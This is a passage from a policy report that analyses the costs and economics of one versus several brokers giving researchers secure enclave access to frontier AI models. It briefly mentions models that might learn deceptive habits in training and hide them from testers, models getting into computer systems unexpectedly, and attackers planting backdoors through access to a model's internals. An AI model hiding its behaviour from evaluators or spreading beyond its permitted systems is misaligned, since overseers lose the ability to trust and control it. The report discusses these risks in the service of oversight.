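Trask, Messing and colleagues put the slowdown from running a model in an enclave at under 5 per cent, but that figure comes from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements of the H100, not from the test itself. Other evidence supports a small slowdown for ordinary use. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work on the same computer with and without the protection, using the newer B200 chip, and found that a correctly configured enclave slowed answers by a low single-digit percentage. Checking the enclave's identity adds little to the cost of a long project because, according to NVIDIA, it is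 typically a single step at the start and does not slow each request.

Secure enclaves slow work on a model's internals more than they slow ordinary use. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test in which the Brussels think tank Pour Demain read the activations of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 chips. The enclave slowed this work by 33 to 38 per cent, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use. McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote for Tinfoil, which sells enclave services, but the figures do little to promote its product.

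The reason is the link between the GPU and the computer's main processor. Inside an enclave the GPU calculates at nearly full speed, but everything that crosses the link has to be encrypted. Normally little crosses it, because the software records the hundreds of operations needed to produce each piece of text and replays them with a single instruction. A tool that copies out activations does not work inside a recording, so it switches the recording off, and the main processor then sends every operation separately.

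Most of the extra time comes from the tool itself. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool attached outside an enclave, and 2.168 seconds with the tool attached inside one. With the tool, the task took about three and a half times as long, and the enclave added 38 per cent to that. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better tool could use the slow method only for the layers under study.

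Cloud companies rent out this hardware by the hour. CloudPrice's *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5* and *Standard NC40ads H100 v5* list the confidential and ordinary versions of Microsoft's one-H100 machine at the same price, $6.98 an hour, in the East US 2 region. In Central US the confidential version costs $7.89. Google charges more for the machine type used in the AVERI test, at least $8,014.71 a month, or about $11 an hour, according to CloudPrice's *a3-highgpu-1g*. Google also adds a surcharge for confidential use. At the rate in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing*, the part of it that covers the machine's 26 virtual processors is about 7 cents an hour.

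A larger model needs a larger machine. *Google Cloud GPU rental pricing* (gpu-cost.pages.dev, 2026) lists an ordinary Google machine with eight H200s, the same number and type of chips as in Pour Demain's test, at $86.76 an hour. A project that needed 100 hours on it would cost $8,676. A slowdown of 5 to 7 per cent would add about $430 to $610, and a slowdown of 33 to 38 per cent would add about $2,900 to $3,300.

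These sums are part of *P*, the cost of each project. A broker that rents by the hour pays nothing for idle GPUs, and two brokers with 20 projects each would rent about as many hours as one with 40. Renting is also easy. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* describes confidential H100 machines as generally available in three locations, with no code changes needed for most AI work. Economies of scale would appear if brokers had to reserve large machines for months at a time, because a big broker could run one project during another's idle hours.

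The largest models could change this. Trask, Messing and colleagues note that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters, so evaluators will need enclaves that span many machines. In 2024, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in such a cluster could leak information about the model. Solving these problems will take research and engineering, and whoever solves them could keep the solution private or publish it.

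### Software that every broker can use

OpenMined has published PySyft, the software it used in both pilots to handle the submission, approval and running of code on private assets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes nearly a decade of work by more than 400 contributors, with early support from organisations including Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta.

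The two largest published grants for this work came through the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy and total just under $17 million. Open Philanthropy's *OpenMined software for AI audits* describes the first, $6 million in September 2023, as support for software that gives outside researchers and auditors access to advanced AI systems. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, reports a later grant of $10,943,400 over two years to use PySyft and secure enclaves to evaluate frontier models.

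OpenMined spends almost all its money on people. According to Siviq, a site that presents the tax filings of American nonprofits, the OpenMined Foundation spent $2,388,315 in 2024, its first year. Contractors, including software engineers and product managers, received $2,044,590 (86 per cent of that). Information technology cost $30,350.

The $17 million in grants that funded PySyft doesn't belong in any broker's cost function, because the software is free and a second broker can install it without anyone paying for it again. Economists call such software non-rival, meaning that one user's copy leaves no less for anyone else. If each broker had to write its own software at that price, two brokers would spend $34 million. The case for a single broker would then be strong, since $17 million is a very large fixed cost for a service with a few dozen customers.

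Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AVERI and two national institutes already share PySyft, which they have used in the pilots. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreed in March 2026 to work with OpenMined on evaluations that keep models and tests confidential. The centre can build on PySyft without becoming a customer of any broker.

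Free software still needs maintenance. If donors stopped paying OpenMined, the brokers would have to share the bill or let the software go unmaintained. Even then, maintenance would cost no less with a single broker, because two brokers could split an annual bill of $2 million and pay the same total. That would change if a broker kept its improvements private, because a rival would have to write its own version and the industry would pay for the work twice.

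### The platform a broker still has to pay for

Each broker would have to install and configure the software, connect it to its own account and record systems, and run it securely. In practice, OpenMined found that organisations would not open new holes in their firewalls, disagreed about whom to trust while using the same infrastructure, and updated their software at different times.

A developer would also want an independent security review before trusting the platform with its model. The best public guide to the size of that job is a review of Private AI Compute, a Google system that processes phone users' data on protected servers. Ten consultants from the security company NCC Group spent 100 person-days on the review between spring and autumn 2025 (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*).

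| Part of the review | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Overall architecture | 21 |
| Cryptography of the encrypted connections and attestation | 20 |
| Selected components, including the front-end server and the software log | 44 |
| Summary report for the public | 15 |

The review gives no price, but at an assumed $2,000 a day it would have cost $200,000. A broker's platform might need less review because it would serve hundreds of people, while Google's serves phone users at large. However, Anderson and colleagues left some things out of scope, including the confidential computing platform the enclaves run on, and a broker would have to repeat part of the work after any major change to its system.

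A second broker might not have to pay for a full review. Part of the 20 days on cryptography went on an open-source library, and anyone who uses the same version can rely on the same findings. Attestation makes this sharing safer because identical builds of a program have matching fingerprints, which let a developer confirm that it is dealing with the software the reviewers examined. The 21 days on architecture and much of the 44 on components concerned Google's own design and would be of little use to anyone else. Two brokers that copied the same design could share more of this work than two that each built their own.

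No broker could share its own organisation. Reviewers would have to look at who holds administrator accounts, how the broker hires staff, and how it responds to a break-in. Google protects its servers' crash records partly through "dual control", which means that no one can open them alone. A broker with the same rule would need at least two authorised people available even if it had only one project. Every broker needs a small team of security staff, lawyers and administrators from its first day, and this team is probably the largest part of *F*.

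Enclaves reduce the risk from a dishonest employee, but they do not remove the need to trust the organisation. Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk from insiders and outsiders, but that Google as a whole could still expose users' data if it chose to. They considered this unavoidable because any practical AI system must process unencrypted data on hardware that somebody built. A broker would rely on chips from outside manufacturers, which would spread that trust among more parties. A developer would still want to know who controlled the broker.

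### Connecting developers and vetting researchers

Connecting a developer to a broker involves an agreement, the developer's security assessment of the broker, and engineering to make the developer's models run in the enclave. The August test showed how hard the engineering can be even for a small model and a willing company. According to OpenMined, Google's security, legal and engineering staff took part, so the developer bears some of *K*. That share still counts in the comparison because subadditivity concerns the total cost of the service, whoever pays.

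Some of the engineering would only have to be done once. If Google rewrote its code so that Gemini used only open functions, every broker could run the result. But each developer would still have to assess each broker's security and negotiate an agreement with it. A second broker that connected the same five developers would add five assessments and five agreements, so *K* is the item that most resembles a fixed cost of adding a broker.

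Vetting is different because most of it has to be done for each researcher. Checks and training do not become much cheaper per person as a broker grows, and if each researcher uses only one broker, two brokers together carry out the same number of checks as one would.

Vetting costs fall when developers accept the same check of each researcher. If 100 researchers each want to study the models of five companies and every company does its own vetting, the companies carry out 500 checks. If all five accept a broker's checks, the broker carries out 100. The companies have reason to be wary, since a mistake by the broker would put their models at risk. Two brokers could also accept each other's checks, so a researcher who used both would need only one.

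Reviewing code and results takes people's time on every project, however large the broker. Mock versions of the model reduce this work because researchers can find their own errors before anyone reviews the code, and lists of approved operations reduce it too. Trask, Messing and colleagues want the process to need almost no human work and to become as simple as the lock icon that shows web users a connection is secure.

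If automation makes each project cheaper, a second broker will add proportionally more to the bill. Suppose that each project costs $20,000 and each broker has fixed costs of $500,000. With 40 projects in total, one broker spends $1.3 million and a second adds 38 per cent. If automation cuts the cost per project to $5,000, one broker spends $700,000 and a second adds 71 per cent. The extra cost is $500,000 in both cases, but funders may find it harder to justify when it is a larger share of the bill.

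### Counting the contracts

The saving in contracts is the simplest argument for a broker, and the earlier example of 40 institutions and five developers extends easily to several brokers. If each of *b* brokers signs with all *d* developers, and each of *r* institutions joins *m* brokers, the number of agreements is

*bd* + *mr*.

Two brokers therefore need 10 agreements with the developers. The total is 50 if each institution joins one broker, which adds 40 agreements, and 90 if each joins both, which adds 80.

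| Arrangement | Agreements with developers | Agreements with institutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deals | 200 | – | 200 |
| One broker | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Two brokers, each institution joins one | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Two brokers, each institution joins both | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Two brokers, each developer signs with only one, institutions join both | 5 | 80 | 85 |

One broker removes 155 of the 200 agreements. Two brokers remove 150 if each institution can reach every developer through whichever one it joins, and 110 if every institution has to join both. Most of the reduction comes from having any broker at all, and going from two brokers to one may remove as few as five more agreements. Institutions would have a reason to join both if developers split between the brokers, as in the last row. Exclusive deals between developers and brokers could therefore create more paperwork for researchers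 than a second broker would by itself.

The number of deals depends on how many developers' models each institution wants to study. If each of the 40 institutions studied only one developer's models, they would need 40 direct deals, fewer than the 45 needed with a broker. One broker reduces the number of deals once institutions deal with more than 1.125 developers each on average. With two brokers, the threshold is 1.25 if each institution joins one and 2.25 if every institution joins both. The six outside organisations with announced deals in late 2026 averaged only about 1.2 developers each.

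But some agreements take more legal work than others. Suppose that a negotiated contract takes ten days of legal work, counting both sides, and a standard form takes half a day to read and sign. Two hundred negotiated direct deals would take 2,000 days. One broker that negotiated with five developers and offered 40 institutions a standard form would need 70 days. Two brokers would need 120 days if each institution joined one, and 140 if every institution joined both. The first broker would therefore save 1,930 days, and a second would add 50 to 70. Even at today's average of 1.2 developers per institution, direct deals for the 40 institutions would take about 470 days, so a broker would save legal work without much reducing the number of signatures.

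A standard contract could save much of this work without a broker. If the five developers spent ten days each agreeing on common terms, and institutions then signed the standard form with each developer, the 200 agreements would take 150 days. That is still more than two brokers would need, and the gap widens if institutions' lawyers take longer over the form. At two days per form, direct deals would take 450 days, compared with 130 for one broker and 180 to 260 for two.

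Standard terms would also reduce the work of adding a second broker. If the developers had settled terms with one broker, and a second accepted them unchanged at half a day per developer, the second broker's five agreements would take two and a half days instead of 50.

Developers may not agree to common terms, since their deals in late 2026 varied so much. Even a developer willing to accept standard terms on confidentiality and liability might insist on negotiating the publication rules, because those determine what the public learns about its models. Someone would also still have to vet researchers and run an enclave. A standard contract therefore provides only part of the savings a broker does, but without the contract, that part would be the strongest reason not to have two brokers.

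## One broker or several: a worked cost comparison

This comparison of one broker with several uses round, illustrative assumptions of the same order as the published costs of similar software and security reviews. Each broker spends $5 million a year on its platform, which covers security staff, lawyers, administrators and regular outside reviews. Five developers take part, and connecting one developer to one broker costs $300,000 a year, including staff time on both sides. Each project costs $60,000, of which $20,000 is for vetting the research team, $30,000 for reviewing its code and results, and $10,000 for computing.

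A broker that connects all five developers therefore spends $6.5 million a year before its first project. If *b* brokers do this and share *q* projects, their total cost in millions of dollars is

*C* = 6.5*b* + 0.06*q*.

At 200 projects a year, one broker costs $18.5 million and two cost $25 million, or 35 per cent more. At 1,000 projects, the totals are $66.5 million and $73 million, so the second broker adds 10 per cent. On these assumptions, one broker is cheaper at any number of projects, so brokering is a natural monopoly.

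The second broker's $6.5 million comes to $32,500 per project at 200 projects and $6,500 per project at 1,000. Researchers or their funders would be paying that much for a choice of broker.

### What competition would have to save

Two brokers might each work more cheaply than a sole broker would, since each could lose researchers to the other. Let *s* be the share by which competition cuts the cost of a project. The second broker pays for itself when the saving on all the projects equals what it spends before its first one:

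0.06*qs* = 6.5, which gives *s* ≈ 108/*q*.

To cover the cost of a second broker, project costs would have to fall by 54 per cent at 200 projects and 11 per cent at 1,000. Below 108 projects no cut would be enough, because the projects together cost less than the second broker.

Most of the cut would have to come from staff time, because brokers buy computing from cloud companies at the market price. At 200 projects, two brokers would have to do $50,000 worth of vetting and review for $17,500. At 1,000 projects, they would have to do the same work for $43,500, and a complacent sole supplier could easily be wasting the $6,500 difference.

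Competition might also push brokers to run their platforms and connections more cheaply. If it cut every cost by the same proportion, two brokers would cost the same in total as one if that cut were 26 per cent at 200 projects or 9 per cent at 1,000.

### Changing the assumptions

| Assumption | One broker, 200 projects | Two brokers, 200 projects | Change | One broker, 1,000 projects | Two brokers, 1,000 projects | Change |
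|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $18.5m | $25.0m | +35% | $66.5m | $73.0m | +10% |
| Platform costs $1m | $14.5m | $17.0m | +17% | $62.5m | $65.0m | +4% |
| Platform for work on internals costs $15m, and both brokers build it | $28.5m | $45.0m | +58% | $76.5m | $93.0m | +22% |
| Same, but only one broker builds it | $28.5m | $35.0m | +23% | $76.5m | $83.0m | +8% |
| Vetting costs $5,000 a team | $15.5m | $22.0m | +42% | $51.5m | $58.0m | +13% |
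| Large brokers are harder to manage | $19.3m | $25.4m | +32% | $86.5m | $83.0m | −4% |

Researchers who read and alter a model's internals need a more secure environment than those who only query it. The broker might have to run enclaves across many machines, monitor sessions more closely and keep a guarded room for the most sensitive work. If that raises the platform's cost to $15 million and both brokers build one, the second broker adds $16.5 million. At 200 projects, the projects themselves cost $12 million in total, so competition could not recover the added cost even if it made them free. If the second broker sticks to simpler work, it adds only $6.5 million. The more secure environment is therefore worth building only once, whether one broker keeps it or several share it.

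Cheaper vetting, such as automated review, lowers the total cost but makes the second broker a larger share of it. Some evidence suggests that checks on outsiders can be lighter when they see less. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 pilot in which researchers studied whether the French video platform Dailymotion recommended suggestive videos more than others. The researchers worked from mock data, as in the 2024 enclave pilot, and never saw the real data. According to Beers and Toner, this spared both sides an extensive legal review. A broker might save less, though, because Dailymotion's data was far less sensitive than an unreleased AI model.

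Two brokers can be cheaper only in the last row of the table. That row adds a coordination cost, as in the earlier example of rising average cost. Each project a broker takes on adds $20 to the cost of every project it runs, so a broker with 200 projects spends an extra $4,000 on each, and one with 1,000 spends an extra $20,000. Splitting 1,000 projects evenly between two brokers halves the coordination cost, saving $10 million, which is more than the second broker's $6.5 million. Two brokers become cheaper above √(2 × 6,500,000/20), or about 806 projects. The $20 is a guess, and at $10 one broker would still be cheaper at 1,000 projects.

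One large broker would get projects through review faster than two smaller ones with the same total staff. Suppose 200 projects arrive at random over 50 working weeks, or four a week, and the broker's reviewers can finish five a week. In the simplest queueing model, a project takes 1/(5 − 4) = 1 week on average from submission to completion. If two brokers each have half the projects and half the reviewers, the average rises to 1/(2.5 − 2) = 2 weeks, because one broker's reviewers may sit idle while projects wait at the other. If a week's delay costs a team $5,000 in salaries, the split costs researchers an extra $1 million a year.

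A sole broker's queue can still grow very long if the broker runs close to capacity. If 4.8 projects arrive each week and the number of reviewers stays the same, the average wait rises from one week to five. Hiring another reviewer would fix this at far lower cost than adding a second broker, although a broker with no rival has less reason to do so.

The result depends mostly on the number of projects. Doubling it has the same effect on the necessary saving *s* as halving what each broker spends before its first project. A platform might plausibly cost from $1 million to $15 million, but the number of projects could vary even more widely, from about ten a year to 1,000. The cost of connecting developers matters much less. Doubling it to $600,000 each would raise the second broker's extra cost at 200 projects only from 35 to 40 per cent.

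### How many projects the law will bring

Several governments now want outsiders to examine frontier developers. Most of what they ask for is auditing, which has little use for a broker.

Illinois comes closest to guaranteeing a number of audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A missed audit can cost the developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. California and New York regulate similar companies but don't require a yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

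The auditor checks whether the company has followed its published safety framework, made the required disclosures and set up adequate internal controls. Much of the evidence is in documents, which the company must show the auditor unredacted. The company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. A broker's enclave would add little to that arrangement.

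The Illinois law may create some demand for work on the models themselves. A company's framework has to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model has to state the extent of their involvement. But the law sets no minimum, so a company could comply by reporting that it involved no outsiders in testing a particular model.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed in early December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also promised minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, but set no date for the auditors to finish. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord does not define an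 independent auditor, prescribe tests or require anyone to publish the results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that some of the controls are meant to stop models getting into computer systems unexpectedly. Auditors would have to study those controls inside the company. The companies will almost certainly sign direct contracts, because no broker is in business yet and they have less than a month to choose.

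If all six signatories meet the Illinois thresholds, the state will require six audits a year, and the accord calls for auditors at the same six companies. A single firm could probably do both jobs at each company. Illinois will also let developers comply through a federal law or guidance document that requires equivalent audits. The accord does not qualify because it isn't binding, but if Congress turned it into law, a federal audit could replace the state one. The number of audits would then stay near six a year instead of doubling.

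Companies don't need an audit to do business in California, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), although CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* gives the impression that audits are compulsory. The two laws regulate the auditors, who must register from 2029 if they check compliance with state AI law. The laws may still create some demand for audits, because an audit can reduce a company's liability for harm. The governor has also raised the idea of putting state-credentialed verifiers inside frontier companies, which would bypass a broker too.

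The EU's code of practice offers a broker more work, because it covers evaluations of the models. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories commit to giving outside evaluators access that can include internal components and versions without safeguards. The code doesn't specify how many evaluations there should be, so any estimate is a guess. If five developers each released four major models a year and three outside teams evaluated each model, there would be 60 projects a year.

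Many of those projects wouldn't need a broker's environment. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 may be enough for a minor update, that AL2 suits a significant jump in ability, and that AL3 suits a step change or a release decision that depends on the results. A developer can provide AL1 through an API. If a quarter of the evaluations needed more than AL1, a broker would get 15 projects a year.

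With 60 projects, one broker would cost $10.1 million, or about $168,000 a project, and two would cost 64 per cent more. With 15 projects, even one broker would cost nearly $500,000 a project, and developers and evaluators would probably do better to deal with each other directly.

### Demand from open-ended research

An audit checks a company against a list of requirements. The company usually pays, and the number of audits depends on the number of companies. Researchers choose their own questions and often want to try the same method on several companies' models, so they are the customers who could keep a broker busy. But they rely on grants or public money, which nobody is required to provide.

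If each institution ran five projects a year, 200 projects would require 40 institutions and 1,000 would require 200. Six institutions had announced deals in late 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes companies turning to a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. In the article, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, sees money as the main problem and asks who will pay for the work. Running 200 projects through one broker would cost $18.5 million a year, more than OpenMined's two largest grants combined.

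Some of the deeper work may also go to people inside the companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's embedded evaluators are to observe how the company trains its models. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training runs as well as finished models, because it worries that a model may develop deceptive habits during training and learn to hide them before the final test. According to MINT Research, Apollo expects outside evaluators to pool expertise across companies, which is close to what a broker's customers would want. But Apollo would have them test unfinished models on machines the developer controls, with tight limits on what can leave those machines. A broker could supply vetted people and standard contracts for such work, and the developer could supply the secure environment.

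A law giving researchers a right of access would help a broker more than the audit laws would. OpenMined's system lets a model's owner reject any question, but Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to cooperate with important research. They cite a proposed American law that would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. A similar law for AI would bring in more projects, and each would cost the broker less if a public agency did the vetting.

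Without such a law, a new broker is more likely to handle dozens of projects a year than hundreds. At that scale, a second broker could not pay for itself, no matter how efficient competition made them both.

### Security as a cost

Hurel and colleagues rated permission to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. They rated asking questions and reading the answers among the least dangerous, although a patient attacker can learn from that too. Stolen credentials and accounts left open after a project make every kind of access riskier. A second broker adds more staff whose passwords can be stolen and more accounts that somebody has to remember to close.

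Using several brokers also means more work for developers. Hurel and colleagues make the developer and the outside organisation jointly responsible for most procedural safeguards and all contractual ones. These include security training, an assessment of the outsider's defences before access begins, rules for reporting a breach and a checklist for ending access. A developer would have to repeat these steps with each broker. The $300,000 connection cost allows for this work but not for the shortage of experienced staff that Charnock and colleagues warn of. They suggest appointing a dedicated liaison and adopting common standards to shorten negotiations.

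However, attackers would gain more by breaching a single broker than by breaching one of several. Hurel and colleagues recount a theft that Google reported in August 2025. Attackers stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and used them to copy large volumes of those companies' data. A breach of a broker connected to five developers could expose all five in the same way.

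As a rough calculation, suppose each broker has a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach each year, and a breach costs each connected developer $50 million. The expected loss with one broker is 0.02 × 5 × $50 million, or $5 million a year. With two brokers that each connect all five developers, it is $10 million. When these losses are included, the second broker raises the total cost at 200 projects by 49 per cent instead of 35 per cent. A sole broker would appeal more to attackers, but it would have to be twice as likely to suffer a breach as each of the two for the expected losses to be equal.

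If each developer signed with only one of the two brokers, the expected loss would fall back to $5 million, and a single breach could not expose all five developers. But a researcher who wanted to compare all five companies' models would have to go through both brokers.

The probability and the loss are guesses. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they list are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. If the chance of a breach is 2 per cent, the extra expected loss from a fully connected second broker exceeds its running cost once a breach costs each developer over $65 million. Leaked weights could easily cost more, since training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

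Enclaves reduce the damage from a breach if developers release a separate key for each project, because an intruder who took over the broker could then reach, at worst, the material for projects under way. If two brokers each ran half the projects, a breach of either would expose half as much, so their combined expected loss would be about the same as a sole broker's. If the broker instead holds standing credentials that open all five companies' models, adding a second broker doubles the expected loss, no matter how few projects it runs.

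A breach or outage at a sole broker would also stop everyone's work. If it closed for a month while developers investigated, about 17 of 200 projects would stall. Two brokers would close twice as often between them but stall half as many projects each time, so the average delay would be the same. With two, however, urgent work could move to the one still open. This could matter a lot before a model's release, because a month-long closure could use up the 20 business days that the EU code sets as the minimum for most evaluations. A project could move only if the developer had connected both brokers and accepted the same vetting from each. One flaw might also close both brokers if they ran the same software in the same cloud.

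A cheaper form of insurance would be a small reserve broker that only let researchers query models, which is among the least risky kinds of access. With a $1 million platform and connections to all five developers, it would cost $2.5 million a year and raise the total bill by about 14 per cent at 200 projects. AL3 projects would still have to wait for the main broker to reopen.

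## Whether the threat of entry would discipline a single broker

On the earlier assumptions, one broker would handle 200 projects a year for $18.5 million, and two would need $25 million. But with only one broker, researchers would have nowhere else to go if it overcharged them or worked slowly. The theory of contestable markets suggests that the threat of entry may prevent this. If a rival could enter and leave without loss, a sole supplier would have to behave as if it had competitors.

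### How a rival could hold fees down without opening

Baumol calls a market contestable if entry is free and exit costs nothing. His definition rests on three premises:

- Equal technology: an entrant can work as cheaply as the incumbent (the supplier already in the market), and customers think its service is as good.
- No sunk costs: a firm that leaves can recover what it spent on entering, apart from ordinary wear and tear.
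- Slow replies: the entrant can undercut the incumbent and collect a profit before the incumbent changes its price.

Suppose all three hold for the broker with 200 projects, whose costs come to $92,500 a project. If it charges $120,000, it earns $5.5 million a year in profit. A rival could copy the service, charge $115,000 and take every customer. The rival would earn $4.5 million a year until the incumbent cut its fee, and could then leave with its gains. Baumol calls this hit-and-run entry. It is profitable at any fee above $92,500, so the incumbent cannot charge more than that for long. The costs include a normal return on capital, so the broker can stay in business at that fee but earns no excess profit.

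The threat of entry also removes waste. Suppose the broker makes no profit but employs too many people, so it spends $22 million a year and charges $110,000. An efficient rival could charge $105,000 and earn $2.5 million a year.

The broker also could not sell one service below its marginal cost and recover the loss from other customers, because a rival would take the profitable customers and leave the others.

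Baumol offered perfect contestability as a benchmark and said that real markets rarely, if ever, reach it. A broker would meet some of his conditions much better than others.

### What an entrant would lose by leaving

An entrant could match the incumbent's equipment by renting the same enclaves and installing the same free software. But Baumol's first premise also requires customers to think as well of the entrant's service as of the incumbent's. Developers want a broker that has kept other companies' secrets for years, which a new broker cannot have done, however careful it is.

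Most of what an entrant spends on winning developers' trust is sunk.

| What an entrant needs | Rough cost | What it recovers on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave machines | About $7 an hour for one H100 | It stops paying rent |
| Enclave software | Free | Nothing to recover |
| Independent security review | $200,000 | Nothing |
| Agreements and technical connections with five developers | $1.5 million | Nothing |
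| A reputation for keeping secrets | Years of work without a breach | Nothing |

These figures use the earlier assumptions and treat the first year's connection costs as sunk. Those costs are $1.7 million, less than a tenth of what the sole broker spends in a year.

Entry would also take much longer than the incumbent's response. The incumbent can announce a lower fee in an email, while the entrant has to pass a security review, negotiate with each developer and get each company's models running in its enclaves. The review of Google's Private AI Compute alone ran from spring to autumn. Because the entrant would deal with the same companies as the incumbent, the incumbent would probably hear about the entrant months before it opened.

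The threat of entry is weaker when an entrant's sunk costs are higher or the incumbent replies faster. Let *S* be the entrant's sunk cost, *L* the time in years before the incumbent matches the entrant's fee, and *π* the incumbent's excess profit per year. Hit-and-run entry is profitable only if *πL* > *S*, so the incumbent can keep an excess profit of up to *S*/*L* per year without attracting such entry.

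| Time before the incumbent replies | Excess profit safe from entry, per year | Per project, at 200 projects |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $20.4 million | $102,000 |
| Six months | $3.4 million | $17,000 |
| One year | $1.7 million | $8,500 |
| Three years | $0.57 million | $2,800 |

If the incumbent can respond to a new entrant within a month, it could more than double its fee before hit-and-run entry became worthwhile. Researchers' budgets would limit the fee long before the threat of entry did.

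### The critics and the defenders

Marius Schwartz and Robert Reynolds argued in 1983 that the theory's result depends on the entrant recovering its sunk costs before the incumbent can react, and that even small departures from this assumption can leave a monopolist free to charge a monopoly price. In *The Nature and Scope of Contestability Theory* (1986), Schwartz added that a fast response by the incumbent makes hit-and-run entry unprofitable even when exit is easy. He thought the available evidence showed that incumbents do respond fast enough.

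The economist Joseph Stiglitz took the argument further in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition* (1987). He supposed that two identical firms would compete so fiercely that the price fell to marginal cost. An entrant could then not recover even one dollar of sunk costs. Expecting this, potential rivals would stay out, and the incumbent could charge the full monopoly price.

Stiglitz found some sunk cost in almost every investment. An airline can resell an aircraft, but it cannot recover what it spent on advertising or working out its routes.

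He also worked out two remedies. A government could subsidise entry, or it could set a minimum price slightly above

*c* + 2*E*/*D*,

where *c* is the marginal cost, *E* the entry cost and *D* the number of units customers buy at that price. Two firms that split the market at this price would each recover *E*. When entry costs are small, the minimum price is barely above marginal cost. But each broker would have to cover $6.5 million a year before its first project, so the minimum fee at 200 projects would be $60,000 + 2 × $6.5 million/200, or $125,000. That is 35 per cent more than an efficient sole broker would need to charge. Stiglitz doubted that either remedy was generally a good idea.

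The economist William Shepherd argued in 1984 that the theory's assumptions contradict each other. A rival small enough for the incumbent to ignore cannot take enough customers to restrain it, while a rival that could replace the incumbent overnight would provoke a response. Shepherd (1995) made the case again in *Contestability vs. Competition*, calling the theory "not robust to imperfections".

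If a university office handled five of the 200 projects, the incumbent broker might not respond, but the other 195 teams would still pay the incumbent's fee. A rival that wanted to handle all 200 would first need every developer's approval.

Baumol had guessed that small imperfections would not change the outcome abruptly. He pointed out that the same industries have similar structures in different countries. For example, no free-market economy has a handful of companies running its farms or 10,000 firms making its cars. This is reasonable evidence that market pressure affects how many firms survive, but it is weak evidence about what they charge. A country with one water company in each town may have the cheapest possible structure and still have high water bills.

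The defenders' better reply is that an entrant need not race the incumbent if it signs customers to contracts before spending much money. If 40 institutions signed three-year contracts with a newcomer, the incumbent could not win them back by cutting its fee the next week. The longer the contracts run relative to the life of the sunk investment, the closer the market comes to being contestable. In the table above, three-year contracts would limit the broker's safe excess profit to about $2,800 a project.

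Schwartz thought that the threat of entry through long-term contracts was also unlikely to discipline a monopolist much. Stiglitz argued that his result still holds when firms compete by offering contracts, as long as an entrant has to sink some cost before it can compete. A new broker would face such a cost if institutions refused to sign until it had the developers' approval. But a large funder could make the threat of entry credible at little cost by promising to move its researchers to any newcomer that got the approval and charged less. A formal contest for the whole contract would put the same pressure on the existing broker more directly.

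### Airline fares under threat

Airlines seemed an ideal test of the theory because a company can move its aircraft to another route if one becomes unprofitable. Early supporters argued that many routes between smaller cities were natural monopolies that rivals could easily contest. By 1986, two of the theory's founders thought that it probably fitted trucks, barges and buses better than passenger airlines.

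Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, used the expansion of Southwest Airlines, a low-fare carrier, to measure the effect of a threat of entry separately from the effect of entry. When Southwest served the airports at both ends of a route but did not yet fly between them, its chance of starting the route was 18.5 per cent per quarter, about 70 times higher than when it served only one of the airports, so established airlines could anticipate its entry.

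Goolsbee and Syverson used a 10 per cent sample of domestic tickets from 1993 to 2004 to study 704 threatened routes. They compared seven major airlines' fares with the same airlines' fares on the same routes two to three years before Southwest reached the second airport.

| Stage | Change in the established airlines' fares |
|---|---|
| Three quarters before Southwest serves both airports | −13% |
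| Southwest starts serving the second airport | −17% |
| At least three quarters later, with Southwest still not on the route | −24% |
| Southwest starts flying the route | −21% |
| At least three quarters after that | −29% |

More than half of Southwest's eventual effect on fares therefore came before it flew the route. The 24 per cent fall may overstate the effect of waiting, since Southwest may have held off longest where fares had dropped most. Falling airport costs do not explain the pattern. When Goolsbee and Syverson allowed for the airlines' fares on other routes from the same airports, the drop when Southwest reached the second airport was still 15 per cent.

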